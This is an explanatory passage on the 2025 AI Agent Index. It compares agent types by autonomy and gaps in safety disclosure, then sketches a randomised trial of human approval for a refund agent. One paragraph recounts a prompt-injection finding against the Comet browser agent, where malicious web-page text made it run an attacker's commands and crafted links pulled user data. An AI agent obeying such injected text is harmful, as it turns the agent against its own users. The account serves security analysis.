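*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers applied the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' scale and looked for public information on eight safety topics for each agent. The table's last column sorts the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns by type.

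| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy level (1–5) | Safety information missing | Agents with known incidents or concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with tools | 12 | 1–3 | 44% | 3 |
| Browser agent | 5 | 4–5 | 60% | 2 |
| Company workflow agent, once in use | 13 | Often 3–5 | 66% | 3 |

The two groups that tend to have more autonomy also have more gaps in their safety information. Of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25, and they found third-party testing for only 3. Buyers have good reason to ask more questions about agents in these two groups, but missing information doesn't prove that an agent is dangerous. Companies that sell workflow agents may run tests they don't publish.

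Browser agents have the highest share with known problems, two of five, compared with three of 12 chat assistants. But this difference could be due to chance. If browser agents had the same 25% rate as chat assistants, at least two of the five would still have a known problem about 37% of the time. The table also doesn't account for how much people use each product, and a million users have far more opportunities to discover a fault than a thousand.

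The amount of public information about an agent also affects the count of known problems. Claude Code, the only agent with information on all eight safety topics, is among those with known problems. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on only one topic each. Manus's agent is on the list of known problems. Moonshot AI's agent isn't, but so little has been published about it that an outsider can't tell whether it is safer.

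In 2025, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, operated at one of the highest levels of autonomy. Once a user gave it a task, it proceeded without asking for approval, and the user couldn't easily intervene. That year, security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands, and that specially written links could extract data from connected services. Comet was vulnerable because it treated text from strangers as instructions, and the lack of an approval step gave users less chance to stop an attack.

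Staufer and colleagues also had trouble giving each product one level. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designed them and could reach level 5 once they ran automatically. Researchers would need to know which setting was in use at the time of an incident to connect it with a level, and the Index doesn't include that information. It also left out the least autonomous systems, so it offers no comparison with agents whose users direct every step.

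### A trial the refund company could run

The refund company is in a better position than these researchers because it handles thousands of similar claims a day. It could randomly assign each claim to approval or automatic payment, and have auditors check the final decisions without knowing which group a claim was in. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable, and auditing every claim in the trial would reveal harms that no customer reported.

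If the agent gets 0.5% of claims wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, customers would receive wrong decisions on 0.2% of claims with approval and 0.5% without it. The company would need about 6,100 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is little more than a day's claims, but auditing them would take about 1,000 hours at five minutes a claim.

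Serious harm is much harder to study because it is rarer. If one claim in 10,000 exposed a customer's private data and reviewers again prevented 60% of these cases, the company would need about 305,000 claims in each group. Handling these claims would take the agent two months, and auditing them would take more than 50,000 hours. The company would probably have to rely on complaints and security alerts instead, which would miss some of the harm.

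The results of even a successful trial would apply only to the agent tested, the model it used at the time and the reviewers who took part. An insurer would need similar results from many companies before it could set premiums by autonomy level. The evidence published so far wouldn't justify a higher or lower premium for an agent on the basis of its level alone.
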